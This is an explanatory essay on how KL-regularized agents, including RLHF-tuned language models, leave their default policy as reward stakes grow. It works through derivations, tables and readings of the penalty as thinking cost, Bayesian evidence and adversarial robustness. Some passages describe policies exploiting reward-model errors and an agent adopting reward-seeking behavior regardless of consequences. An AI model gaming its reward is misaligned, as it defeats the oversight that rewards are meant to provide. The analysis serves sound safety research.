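# How the caution of KL-regularized agents changes as stakes are scaled up

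## KL-regularized choice, and what stakes and caution mean

A KL-regularized agent maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers use such agents to model people and machines that cannot think through every option, and AI developers train language models to maximize the same formula. If every payoff is multiplied by ten and the penalty is left unchanged, the agent departs from its default more readily, although it now has ten times as much to lose. How worrying this is depends largely on what "stakes" and "caution" mean, and each word has more than one meaning.

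### The agent and its default

Suppose an agent chooses between two options and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. "Hold" gives a reward of 0. "Act" gives 3 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its mean reward is 2.7 − 1 = 1.7. A policy assigns a probability to each option in every situation the agent can meet. Here there is one situation with two options, so the probability of Act is enough to describe the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat, whose policy turns the heater on or off at each room temperature and whose reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and each option is a complete reply.

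The default policy, written π0, is the one that incurs no KL penalty. It is also called the reference, base or prior policy. In this example, an agent following it picks Act 1% of the time.

KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from π0. For each option, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its default probability, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

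KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats. An agent that always Acts is a hundred times more likely to Act than the default, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. An agent that never Acts has a divergence of only 0.01 nats. A policy's divergence is large if it often does what the default rarely does, but small if it only stops doing something the default rarely did. If the default gave Act no probability at all, any policy that sometimes Acts would have infinite divergence. Swapping the two policies in the formula also changes the result, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

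The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0)

where E_π[r] is the mean reward under π and τ, the KL penalty, is the reward given up per nat. Set τ = 1 and a few candidate policies compare as follows.

| Chance of Act | Mean reward | Divergence (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 1% (default) | 0.017 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0.085 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
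| 50% | 0.850 | 1.614 | −0.764 |
| 100% | 1.700 | 4.605 | −2.905 |

Act is the better option on average, so without the penalty the agent would always choose it. With the penalty, its best policy is to Act about 5% of the time. This calculation uses only Act's mean payoff of 1.7, so the result would be the same if Act yielded exactly 1.7 every time. The formula therefore includes no risk aversion.

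### Where the formula comes from, and its letters

One source of the penalty is the theory of bounded rationality, which studies decisions made with limited time, memory or computation. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive the penalty from a model of search in which the agent draws options at random from its default until the one it wants turns up. Act turns up once in a hundred draws on average, and the penalty for settling on it is proportional to the logarithm of 100, which is the 4.6 nats again. On this view the penalty represents the effort of thinking. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, treat the divergence more loosely, as a proxy for any resource an agent uses up in processing information.

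In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, KL regularization often has a more practical purpose. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the field's uses into two families. One subtracts a penalty for departing from a baseline policy, and the other limits how far each update may move the policy, mainly to keep learning stable. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) covers the simplest learning problem with the penalty, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions and must discover their rewards.

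The most consequential application is fine-tuning language models. Developers start from a model that already writes fluent replies, score its new replies with a reward model trained on human preferences, and penalize divergence from the starting model. The main reason for the penalty, according to Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from such text can score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors. According to Lambert, most implementations of this method still use the penalty as of 2026. But many reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, were trained without it, partly because rewards such as a checked mathematical answer are harder to exploit. In those training runs τ is zero, so a result about τ does not apply directly.

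The original papers use β in opposite ways. Lambert and Zhao multiply the divergence by β, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its default. Gottwald and Braun divide by β, so a larger β lets the policy move further away. Both conventions appear in work on fine-tuning language models, since *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) also divides by β. At β = 10, each nat of divergence lowers the objective by 10 under the first convention and by 0.1 under the second. Some papers use τ instead, including *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Young, Wells and colleagues, 2025) and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025). From here on, τ always means the reward given up per nat, whatever letter a source uses.

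| Source | Penalty as written | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert; Zhao | β · KL | τ = β |
| Gottwald and Braun; Zhao and colleagues | (1/β) · KL | τ = 1/β |
| Ortega and colleagues | (1/α) · KL | τ = 1/α |
| *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* | (1/η) · KL | τ = 1/η |
| Young and colleagues; *Equilibrate RLHF* | τ · KL | none needed |

Even a correctly converted τ may differ from the effective τ, because training stops after finitely many updates, short of the ideal policy. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) trained a language model to pick the next step in two small tasks, one of which was choosing which safety test to run. The formula matched the model's behavior only after they multiplied the nominal penalty by about 3.0 in one task and 3.5 in the other. The model therefore stayed closer to its default than the nominal penalty implied.

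### Three ways to raise the stakes

Restating the payoffs in cents instead of dollars doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Act's mean goes from 1.7 to 170, but τ is measured in dollars per nat, so it must also be converted, from 1 to 100. Every figure in the last column of the first table then grows a hundredfold, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ortega and colleagues describe their version of τ as setting an exchange rate between information and utility, and that rate has to change when the currency does.

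People forget to rescale the penalty coefficient when they rescale rewards, though. If an engineer changes a reward model's scores from a 0–1 range to a 0–100 range and leaves the coefficient where it was, the penalty for departing from the reference policy shrinks to a hundredth of its former size relative to the reward. The task is no more important than before, but the agent chooses as it would if every payoff had really grown a hundredfold.

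That real increase is the second sense, and it is what "higher stakes" means below unless otherwise noted. It multiplies every payoff by a constant k, the stakes multiplier, and leaves τ fixed. At k = 10, Act yields 30 or −100, Hold still yields 0, and the penalty for always Acting is still 4.6. Always Acting is therefore worth 17 − 4.6 = 12.4, compared with 0.17 for staying with the default, whereas at k = 1 the default was worth more.

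Holding τ fixed while everything else grows seems reasonable, at least roughly, if τ represents the effort of thinking, since an hour's thought takes an hour whether the question is where to have lunch or whether to buy a house. If τ is a setting in a training run, it stays fixed until someone changes it. If the penalty instead represents doubt about the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, the effect of scaling can differ.

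Adding the same amount to every reward, unlike multiplying rewards, doesn't change the agent's choice. If the agent gets a bonus of 100 whichever option it picks, every policy gains the same 100. Song and Zhu similarly observe that, for their agents, a reward cancels out if it depends only on where the agent starts and not on where it goes next. A decision can therefore involve enormous sums and still have low stakes in the relevant sense, because only the differences between options affect the choice.

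In the third sense, only the possible loss grows. Suppose Act still pays 3 nine times in ten, but the bad outcome is now −20. The mean falls from 1.7 to 0.7, so the agent has less reason to leave its default. At −27 the mean is 0, and the agent Acts at its starting rate of 1%. At −30 the mean is −0.3, and it Acts even less often than that. In ordinary speech "high stakes" often means something like this, a worse downside with no matching upside, and here the agent becomes more cautious, as common sense would suggest. Doubling every prize and adding a severe penalty for mistakes push the agent in opposite directions, so an experiment that does one tells us little about the effect of the other.

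### Two kinds of caution

Caution can mean staying close to the default or avoiding bad outcomes. The KL penalty directly encourages only the first, which is what "caution" will mean unless noted otherwise.

In the running example, staying close to the default and staying safe mostly go together. The default Acts 1% of the time and a tenth of those attempts go wrong, so it loses 10 in one decision out of a thousand. An agent that Acts 5% of the time loses 10 in one decision out of two hundred, and an agent that always Acts loses 10 in one out of ten. The match isn't perfect even here, since an agent that never Acts differs slightly from the default but is perfectly safe.

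If the default instead Acts 99% of the time, with the same payoffs and τ, an agent that stays close to it loses 10 in about one decision out of ten. Switching to always Holding would incur a KL penalty of 4.6 nats. The same penalty that protected the first agent now keeps this one gambling, so staying close to the default prevents bad outcomes only to the extent that the default is safe.

This matters for AI because developers rarely have a default that they know to be safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) accept that if a disaster is very unlikely under the default, a policy that stays close enough will keep it very unlikely. They worry that the default is usually a prediction of how trusted people behave, which can differ from how they actually behave. Suppose a trusted person never Acts, but a model trained on that person's behavior gives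 Act a probability of 1% because the observations don't rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from its default, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

They also prove a stronger result for an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. When something unprecedented happens, this predictor cannot exclude the possibility that the humans it predicts will start behaving in some new and simple way. Pursuing reward whatever the consequences is simple to describe, so the predictor gives it some probability. An agent can then adopt that behaviour with a KL divergence of only a modest number of nats, however safely the humans behaved before. Real language models are not ideal predictors, so the theorem does not settle what they do. But when the same team trained an agent with the open model Mixtral-8x7B as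 its default, the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this.

High average reward doesn't guarantee the second kind of caution either. Zhao and colleagues trained a small language model, DistilGPT2, to complete one short prompt without swearing. Standard reinforcement learning quickly cut the probability of bad completions and then stalled, because the model rarely produced the remaining ones and so got little training signal about them. A method that sought out low-reward completions and made them less likely kept improving, yet Zhao and colleagues report nearly identical average reward for all the methods. The difference matters little for two-word completions, but a deployed model may answer billions of queries, in which case a failure that occurs once in a million replies would happen thousands of times.

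## Why larger rewards weaken the pull of the default

Multiply every payoff by k, and the agent maximizes k·E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0). At the best policy, it can gain nothing by shifting a little probability from one option to another. Extra probability on option a brings in reward at the rate k·r(a) and adds to the penalty at the rate τ·[ln(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1]. If the gap between these rates were wider for one option than for another, the agent would do better by shifting probability towards it. So k·r(a) − τ·ln(π(a)/π0(a)) must have the same value for every option, and solving for π(a) gives the optimal policy:

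π(a) = π0(a) · exp(k·r(a)/τ) / Z

Z, the sum of π0(a)·exp(k·r(a)/τ) over all options, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, also proves that no other policy does as well, because the objective is strictly concave and so has a single peak.

In the running example, Hold's reward is 0, so its weight stays at the default 0.99 however large the stakes are. Act's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.01·e^1.7, or about 0.055, which is 5.2% of the total, and larger stakes raise it further.

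| k | Chance of Act | Divergence (nats) | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.54 | 2.3% | 20 |
| 3 | 62% | 2.21 | 6.2% | 30 |
| 5 | 98% | 4.42 | 9.8% | 50 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 4.61 | 10% | 100 |

As k rises from 1 to 5, the possible loss grows fivefold and its probability nearly nineteenfold, so the average amount lost to bad outcomes grows about 94 times, as does the average gain. If the rewards are right, the agent is better off leaving its default.

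The stakes and the penalty enter the formula only as the ratio k/τ, so an agent with k = 5 and τ = 1 behaves exactly like one with k = 1 and τ = 0.2. Repeated training can have the same effect as lowering τ. Song and Zhu make the trained model the new default after each round of training, and they show that m ideal rounds are equivalent to a single round with τ divided by m. At ordinary stakes, an agent that reset its default after each round would Act 98% of the time after five rounds.

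### A straight line in the log-odds

Dividing the formula for Act by the formula for Hold removes Z, and taking logarithms leaves

ln( π(Act)/π(Hold) ) = ln( π0(Act)/π0(Hold) ) + (k/τ)·( r(Act) − r(Hold) )

The log-odds therefore change linearly with k. Here they start at −4.6 when k = 0 and rise by 1.7 for each unit of k, reaching zero at about k = 2.7, where the two options are equally likely. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, because the rewards affect the log-odds only through their difference.

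The straight line also means that rarity under the default offers limited protection. Suppose the default picks Act once in a billion decisions instead of once in a hundred. That makes Act ten million times rarer, but the stakes at which it becomes as likely as Hold rise only from 2.7 to 12.2. The agent never chooses an option whose default probability is exactly zero, whatever the stakes, because the option's weight is zero times a finite number. But defaults learned from data seldom contain exact zeros, and Cohen and colleagues' worry about imitating trusted people becomes more serious as k rises.

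With three or more options, the path of any single one can bend back. An option gains probability only while its reward is above the agent's current average:

dπ(a)/dk = (1/τ) · π(a) · ( r(a) − E_π[r] )

Suppose the agent can also run a Trial, a small pilot version of Act with a reward of 1, and that the default is 79% Hold, 20% Trial and 1% Act. Raising the stakes at first makes Trial more likely, from 39% at k = 1 to 62% at k = 3. By then the average reward has passed 1, so Trial's probability starts to fall as Act's rises, reaching 37% at k = 5 and under 2% at k = 10. Someone who tested this agent only at low stakes might conclude that it responds to larger stakes by running more pilots.

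### How fast the divergence grows

The agent's total divergence from its default never bends back. To see why, write λ for k/τ. The derivative of ln Z with respect to λ is the mean reward E_π[r], as Song and Zhu derive, and differentiating again gives the variance of the reward. Substituting the optimal policy into the definition of divergence gives KL = λ·E_π[r] − ln Z. When λ changes, the change in ln Z cancels part of the change in the first term, and what remains is λ·Var_π(r). In terms of k,

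dKL/dk = (k/τ²) · Var_π(r)

The variance here measures how much the options' mean rewards differ, weighted by how often the agent picks each option. It does not include the randomness in Act's reward. Since a variance is never negative, higher stakes never move the agent closer to its default, and they leave its policy unchanged only if all the options it uses have the same mean reward.

In the example, the variance is 1.7² times the chance of Act times the chance of Hold, so it is largest when Act and Hold are equally likely. Divergence grows by about 0.14 nats per unit of k at k = 1, about 2 near k = 3, and 0.28 at k = 5. At very low stakes, doubling k roughly quadruples the divergence, but it remains tiny. An agent can therefore behave almost the same over a wide range of stakes and then change its behavior within a narrow one.

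The divergence cannot exceed −ln π0(best act), the divergence of a policy that always takes the best option, which is 4.6 nats in the running example. If several options tie for best, their combined default probability replaces π0(best act), and Song and Zhu's derivation shows that the agent keeps choosing among them in their default proportions, however large the stakes.

Real training runs follow this curve only roughly. In Song and Zhu's experiments, the predicted and measured changes in choice probabilities had a correlation of 0.76 in one task and 0.89 in the other. The gap between the effective and nominal penalties was close to zero when the penalty was heavy but larger when it was light, so a trained model may respond less to larger rewards than the ideal agent would.

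### One penalty for small and large decisions

The same thing happens when a single agent faces decisions with different stakes. Gottwald and Braun describe an agent that observes one of many situations, each with its own rewards, and incurs the same penalty per nat of divergence from its default in all of them. The optimal policy has the same form in every situation, with that situation's rewards in the exponent. Moving the agent to a situation where rewards are five times as large therefore has the same effect as multiplying all its rewards by five.

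For example, an agent might handle invoices, where Act means paying at once and Hold means waiting for confirmation. The default pays 1% of invoices at once, whatever their size. Of all invoices, 99% have the payoffs of the running example, and the other 1% have payoffs five times as large. With τ = 1, the agent pays 5.2% of the ordinary invoices and 98% of the large ones at once, although most companies would want it to be more cautious with the large ones.

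About half of the agent's mean divergence comes from the one large invoice in a hundred. The mean is only 0.09 nats, so on its own it suggests that the policy has barely moved. Gottwald and Braun start from a limit on the average divergence and derive τ as the Lagrange multiplier that enforces it. Such a limit permits this imbalance, because the agent does best by diverging from the default where doing so earns the most reward.

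Using a separate τ for each situation could remove the imbalance, if each τ were proportional to the size of the rewards there. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the mathematics for decision trees in which every node has its own penalty. But in that paper a low penalty represents plentiful computation, and anyone allocating computation would probably give more to the important nodes. That would lower τ where rewards are large and make the agent even less cautious there.

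### The price of thinking

So far, the default's weaker pull at higher stakes looks like a defect. The main counterargument is that thinking takes effort, and that a sensible agent puts in more of it when more is at stake.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, compare making a decision to compressing a gas. When a piston confines a gas molecule to a fraction p of a box at constant temperature, the work required is proportional to ln(1/p). Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information, but a train takes more effort to turn than a coin, so the effort per unit of information depends on the device. On their account, deciding also narrows the possibilities, from the many things the agent might have done by habit to the few it will do after thought.

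They then derive the logarithm without the physics, from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing. The cost depends only on how probable the remaining possibilities were, it is higher the less probable they were, and it is the same in total whether the narrowing happens in one step or two. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of that probability satisfies all three, and τ is the multiplier. Since τ is a property of the decision-maker, it should stay the same when k rises.

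Economists derived the same formula from a different starting point. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who does not know what the options will pay but can study them first, at a fixed price per unit of information. A firm hiring staff, for instance, decides how long to interview the candidates and what to ask them. They observe that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the price of information by that constant. When more is at stake, the chooser learns more and becomes more likely to pick the option that pays best. For example, a firm would reasonably spend longer interviewing candidates for chief executive than for a summer job.

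This is a good argument that choices should become more responsive to payoffs as payoffs grow, but a weaker one for the exact ratio k/τ. Ortega and Braun illustrate their theory with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10. The agent draws balls with replacement, keeps track of the highest number so far, and stops when another draw would cost more than it is likely to add. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best plan is 35 draws. If the numbers on the balls are ten times as large and the cost per draw is the same, the best plan is about 120 draws, roughly three and a half times as many. Ortega and Braun liken 1/τ to the number of draws, and under that comparison, multiplying the stakes by ten in the KL formula is equivalent to making ten times as many draws.

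This comparison is loose. The theorem bounds the gap between the KL-regularized agent and an agent that keeps the best of many draws, but only by showing that both settle on the best option as the draws increase. With few draws, the two can differ a good deal. For example, an agent with a fixed number of draws keeps the highest-numbered ball however the numbers are scaled, so stakes affect it only if it also decides when to stop drawing.

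How much processing an agent needs depends on how it searches. If each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining options, finding one option in a hundred takes about seven questions, and the number of questions grows logarithmically with the number of options. Matějka and McKay motivate their cost function in this way. If the agent has to inspect options one at a time, the same search takes a hundred draws on average. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) suggests interpreting KL divergence as the minimum processing required by any search strategy. Actual thinking may take more than this minimum, and each further insight may take more processing than the last. Matějka and McKay note that choice depends on the marginal cost of information. If that cost rises steeply, higher stakes lead to little extra thought, and if the agent's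 capacity is fixed, they lead to none.

### What the extra thought is about

Applying this defence to reinforcement learning raises a more serious problem. The inattentive chooser spends its effort learning about the world, but a KL-regularized learner can do so only if its designers provide a way. Otherwise, larger rewards just make it follow its given reward more closely.

Suppose that, in the running example, an inattentive chooser knows that Act yields 3 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, and can learn which case it is in by giving up 1 unit of reward per nat of information. The middle two columns below show the solution to Matějka and McKay's equations for this problem. The last column is for the KL-regularized agent, which has a 1% default and τ = 1 and knows only that Act is worth 1.7 on average.

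| k | Inattentive chooser: chance of Act overall | Inattentive chooser: chance of Act when Act would lose | KL-regularized agent: chance of Act when Act would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 61% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 89% | 0.04% | 5.2% |

At the lowest stakes, the inattentive chooser always Acts without investigating, because Act is good on average, and it takes the loss one time in ten. As the stakes rise it investigates, and by k = 1 it almost never Acts in the bad case. The KL-regularized agent changes in the opposite direction, becoming more than four times as likely to Act in the bad case over the same range. At low stakes it still does far less harm than the inattentive chooser, because it starts from a much safer default.

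Both agents multiply a default probability by the exponential of a payoff. The inattentive chooser uses the true payoff in the case at hand, which it has gathered information about, while the KL-regularized agent uses whatever number its designers supplied. If the designers' figure of 1.7 were a mistake and Act lost money on average, the agent would still choose Act 98% of the time at k = 5. A larger divergence from the default would not uncover the error.

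The defence does hold when the agent can see which case it is in. It too will then Act less in the bad case as k rises, because the reward in its exponent is −10. The defence also holds when the reward function is correct but the agent needs effort to work out which option scores best, as in chess, where checkmate is easy to recognize but hard to find. Ortega and Braun's urn is an example, since the number on each ball is its true value and the agent only has to decide how long to keep drawing.

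Matějka and McKay's model also differs from language-model training in how the default is set. In their model, the default probabilities are the chooser's own average behavior, and the chooser optimizes them. The second column of the table shows them shifting with the stakes, from 100% to 92% to 88% and then slightly up again. Gottwald and Braun prove more generally that if an agent may pick its own default, the best choice is its average behavior across situations. In language-model training, the default is normally the starting model, which stays the same however large the rewards are.

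This changes what the divergence measures. If the default is the agent's own average behavior, the mean divergence equals the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the agent's choices reveal about the situation. The choices of an agent that always Acts reveal nothing, so its divergence is zero, like that of the inattentive chooser at k = 0.1. With a default fixed at 1%, an agent that always Acts has a divergence of 4.6 nats, although it has learned just as little. That divergence can't justify greater confidence when more is at stake, because it gives the agent no better idea of whether Act is wise. This is true even if the divergence could be read as the effort of breaking a habit, in line with Ortega and Braun's description of a decision as the transformation of earlier behavior into new behavior.

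### Rewards as evidence

The same algebra is consistent with more than one interpretation of the penalty. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) derives the same optimization from a game against an imaginary adversary who lowers the agent's payoffs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a statistical interpretation for language models, under which the case for letting stakes matter is much weaker.

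Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The optimal policy has exactly this form. Korbak and colleagues treat the default as the prior, exp(r/τ) as the likelihood and the optimal policy as the posterior. They also show that maximizing the KL-regularized objective is the same as minimizing divergence from this posterior, so the penalty needs no separate justification.

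On this reading, r/τ is a log-likelihood. In the running example, the reward gap of 1.7 favours Act over Hold by a factor of e^1.7, or about 5.5 to 1, which is too little to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against Act. At k = 5, that factor is raised to the fifth power, giving e^8.5, or about 4,900 to 1. Bayesian inference would give the same result for five independent pieces of evidence that each favoured Act by 5.5 to 1, but the agent has only one piece of evidence and counts it five times.

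Higher stakes do not justify treating the evidence as stronger. A blood test that favours a diagnosis by 5.5 to 1 is no more reliable when the disease is fatal than when it is mild. Severity affects whether to treat a patient at a given probability, and perhaps whether to order more tests. If the reward is evidence about which action is good, τ should therefore be multiplied by k whenever the payoffs are, and the agent should keep choosing Act 5.2% of the time.

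One objection is that exp(r/τ) is not the likelihood of anything anyone observed. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the policy is optimal for the reward, and Fan calls the exponential a pseudo-likelihood. A possible reply is that the exponential describes a competent but fallible chooser, who makes fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value, so larger rewards would be stronger evidence about its choice. But this reply adds no independent support, because it assumes that mistakes become rarer as rewards grow, which is what the argument from the effort of thinking was meant to support.

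The inference reading also explains why stakes don't affect some rules. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The evidence for this rule is a factor of 0 for any reply that contains a curse word and 1 for every other reply. Multiplying 0 or 1 by itself any number of times leaves it unchanged, so counting this evidence five times has the same effect as counting it once, and the permitted replies keep their default proportions.

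For graded rewards, double counting ends in what Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse, in which a language model puts all its probability on its highest-scoring outputs. They regard this as a failure even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a useful model should produce varied replies and some measure of its uncertainty. The KL penalty is meant to prevent the collapse, but at a fixed τ, large enough rewards bring it back. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective so far offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as τ, which developers set before training. The reading therefore explains why τ should grow with the stakes but doesn't give a starting value.

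## Reading the penalty as a guard against wrong rewards

Another reading of the same formula ties τ to how wrong the rewards might be, which a designer can at least try to estimate. In the game that Ortega and Lee describe, an imaginary opponent lowers the agent's payoffs, and the KL penalty equals the most that the opponent can take. The agent therefore behaves as if its rewards might be wrong. If the rewards grow while τ stays fixed, the agent becomes less careful, as before, because the errors it guards against stay the same size.

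### The game, step by step

The agent moves first and picks a policy. The opponent sees the policy's probabilities, though not the option that the agent will end up drawing, and subtracts an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each option. A negative Δr(a) raises the reward. The agent receives the mean of what is left, E_π[r − Δr], and the opponent tries to make this as small as possible within one limit:

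Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1

If the opponent changes nothing, every exponential is 1 and the sum is already at its limit of 1, so the opponent can cut one reward only by raising another. The more often the default picks an option, the more the opponent must raise other rewards to cut that option's reward by a given amount. In the running example, where the default Acts 1% of the time and τ = 1, the opponent can take 1 from Act by adding only 0.018 to Hold, but it can never take more than about 0.01 from Hold.

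To find the worst case, write p(a) for π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ). An opponent that uses its whole allowance makes these numbers add up to 1, so p is itself a probability distribution. Since Δr(a) = τ·ln(p(a)/π0(a)), the agent's mean loss is

Σ π(a)·Δr(a) = τ·KL(π‖π0) − τ·KL(π‖p)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The opponent therefore does best by making p equal to the agent's own policy. That gives the worst-case alteration

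Δr(a) = τ·ln( π(a)/π0(a) )

and a mean loss of exactly τ·KL(π‖π0). An agent that maximizes its worst-case reward in this game is solving the same problem as one that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty.

Ortega and Lee's opponent has no fixed limit, but it faces a penalty that grows exponentially with how much it reduces the rewards. Its best reductions differ from the formula above only by the same constant for every option, which doesn't affect the agent's choice. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a much more general version that covers sequences of decisions and any concave objective. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the penalty on the opponent into the limit used here. All three papers use convex duality, a general technique for rewriting one optimization problem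 as another, but for KL divergence the short argument above is enough.

The game also explains why the agent randomizes. Suppose it Acts half the time. The opponent subtracts 3.9 from Act and adds 0.7 to Hold, so Act is worth −2.2 and Hold 0.7, and the agent would gain by Acting less. If it Acts only 2% of the time, the opponent subtracts 0.7 from Act, so Act is worth 1.0 and Hold 0.01, and the agent would gain by Acting more. At 5.2%, the optimal policy from before, the opponent subtracts 1.66 from Act and adds 0.04 to Hold, and both are worth 0.044. Ortega and Lee prove that the agent is always indifferent at the optimum, a familiar property of Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to sequences of decisions, where the opponent's changes make the agent indifferent in every state.

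As Brekelmans and colleagues show, 0.044 is also a lower bound on the agent's true mean reward whenever the errors in its rewards stay within the opponent's limit.

### The cap on the opponent

No term in the opponent's limit can be negative, so none can exceed 1. The opponent can therefore take at most τ·ln(1/π0(a)) from option a. For Act this cap is ln 100, or about 4.6, whatever the value of k, while Act's advantage over Hold is 1.7k, which grows without bound as k increases.

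| k | Act's mean reward | Taken from Act | Share taken | Added to Hold | Chance of Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.66 | 97% | 0.04 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.15 | 93% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.13 | 81% | 0.97 | 62% |
| 5 | 8.5 | 4.59 | 54% | 3.91 | 98% |
| 10 | 17 | 4.61 | 27% | 12.39 | over 99.99% |

The opponent can remove nearly all of Act's advantage at ordinary stakes, but only about a quarter at ten times the stakes, where Acting is worth the risk even in the worst case. Act's advantage exceeds the cap on what the opponent can remove from about k = 2.7, which is also roughly where the agent becomes as likely to Act as to Hold. Making Act rarer under the default raises this cap only logarithmically, so rarity offers little protection at high stakes.

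The "Added to Hold" column shows that the opponent adds 12.39 to Hold, even though it wants to hurt the agent. This barely helps the agent, which hardly ever Holds, and it gives the opponent slightly more allowance for cutting Act. If the agent went back to its default to collect the addition, the opponent's best move would be to alter nothing, and the agent would receive 0.17 instead of 12.4.

Husain and colleagues give a formula that shows the same thing for every kind of regularizer. The opponent's penalty in this formula depends on each alteration divided by τ. Multiplying every reward by k and measuring the alterations in units k times as large gives the original game with τ/k in place of τ. Interpreting the agent's penalty as a guard against wrong rewards therefore does not by itself stop the agent from leaving its default as stakes rise.

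### What a weaker guard looks like

Brekelmans and colleagues plot the opponent's options for a choice between two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. They hold the rewards fixed and vary the penalty, but because the policy depends only on k/τ, lowering τ from 10 to 0.1 has the same effect on behavior as multiplying the rewards by a hundred. When the default picks each action half the time, the opponent can lower either reward by at most 0.69τ. At τ = 10 that limit is 6.9, which is 23 times the gap between the rewards, and the agent picks the better action 51% of the time. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 0.07, less than a quarter of the gap, and the agent picks the better action 95% of the time. As the penalty weakens, the plotted region of altered rewards that the policy is safe against shrinks, and its curved boundary bends towards a right angle.

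They also train agents in a small grid world, where picking up a reward pill earns 5 and stepping in water loses 1. In the square to the left of the goal, the opponent lowers the reward for moving right, towards the pill, and raises the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. Under a heavy penalty, the agent hedges against large changes like these but achieves a lower value for its objective. Under a light penalty, the opponent is weak, and the agent follows almost the same path as one with no penalty.

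The default policy in this grid world moves at random, so an agent that stays close to it is well protected against errors in the rewards. However, that agent wanders into the water more often than one that trusts the rewards.

An earlier paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), studied agents that receive a bonus for random behavior, which leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniformly random default. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine measured the set of rewards the agent is robust to in two ways and got opposite answers about how a larger bonus changes its size. If a larger bonus shrinks the set, as the first measure found, raising the stakes at a fixed τ would strengthen the guard, contrary to the conclusion above.

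Brekelmans and colleagues trace the puzzle to a missing default. Without π0, the limit on the opponent becomes Σ exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1. With two options and no alteration the sum is already 2, so the opponent can't leave the rewards as they are. It must first raise both by 0.69τ, and this required increase grows with τ. Weighting the options by a uniform default removes the required increase, and the guard then grows with τ, as one would expect. Eysenbach and Levine's own experiments fit the corrected account better. In one of them, a simulated robot arm pushed a puck that they displaced partway through, and only the agent trained with the largest bonus coped with the larger displacements. This supports the correction only indirectly, because the disturbance was to the environment and not to the reward.

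### When the feared errors grow too

So far the opponent's allowance has stayed the same as the stakes rose. Whether that is reasonable depends on where reward errors come from. The rest of this argument is derived from the limit above, and none of these papers report it.

Suppose that when every payoff grows k-fold, the errors worth fearing grow by a factor of k^s, where s is some fixed exponent. In the opponent's limit, multiplying every permitted Δr by a constant is the same as multiplying τ by that constant. The right penalty at stakes k is therefore τ·k^s. The agent's policy depends on the ratio of stakes to penalty, which becomes

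k / (τ·k^s) = k^(1−s) / τ

If s is below 1, the ratio rises with k and the agent still moves away from its default, but more slowly than before. If s = 1, the stakes cancel out and the policy stays the same. If s is above 1, the ratio falls and the agent moves back towards its default as the stakes rise.

| Growth of feared errors | Penalty at stakes k | Chance of Act at k = 1 | At k = 5 | At k = 10 |
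|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1 | 5.2% | 98% | over 99.99% |
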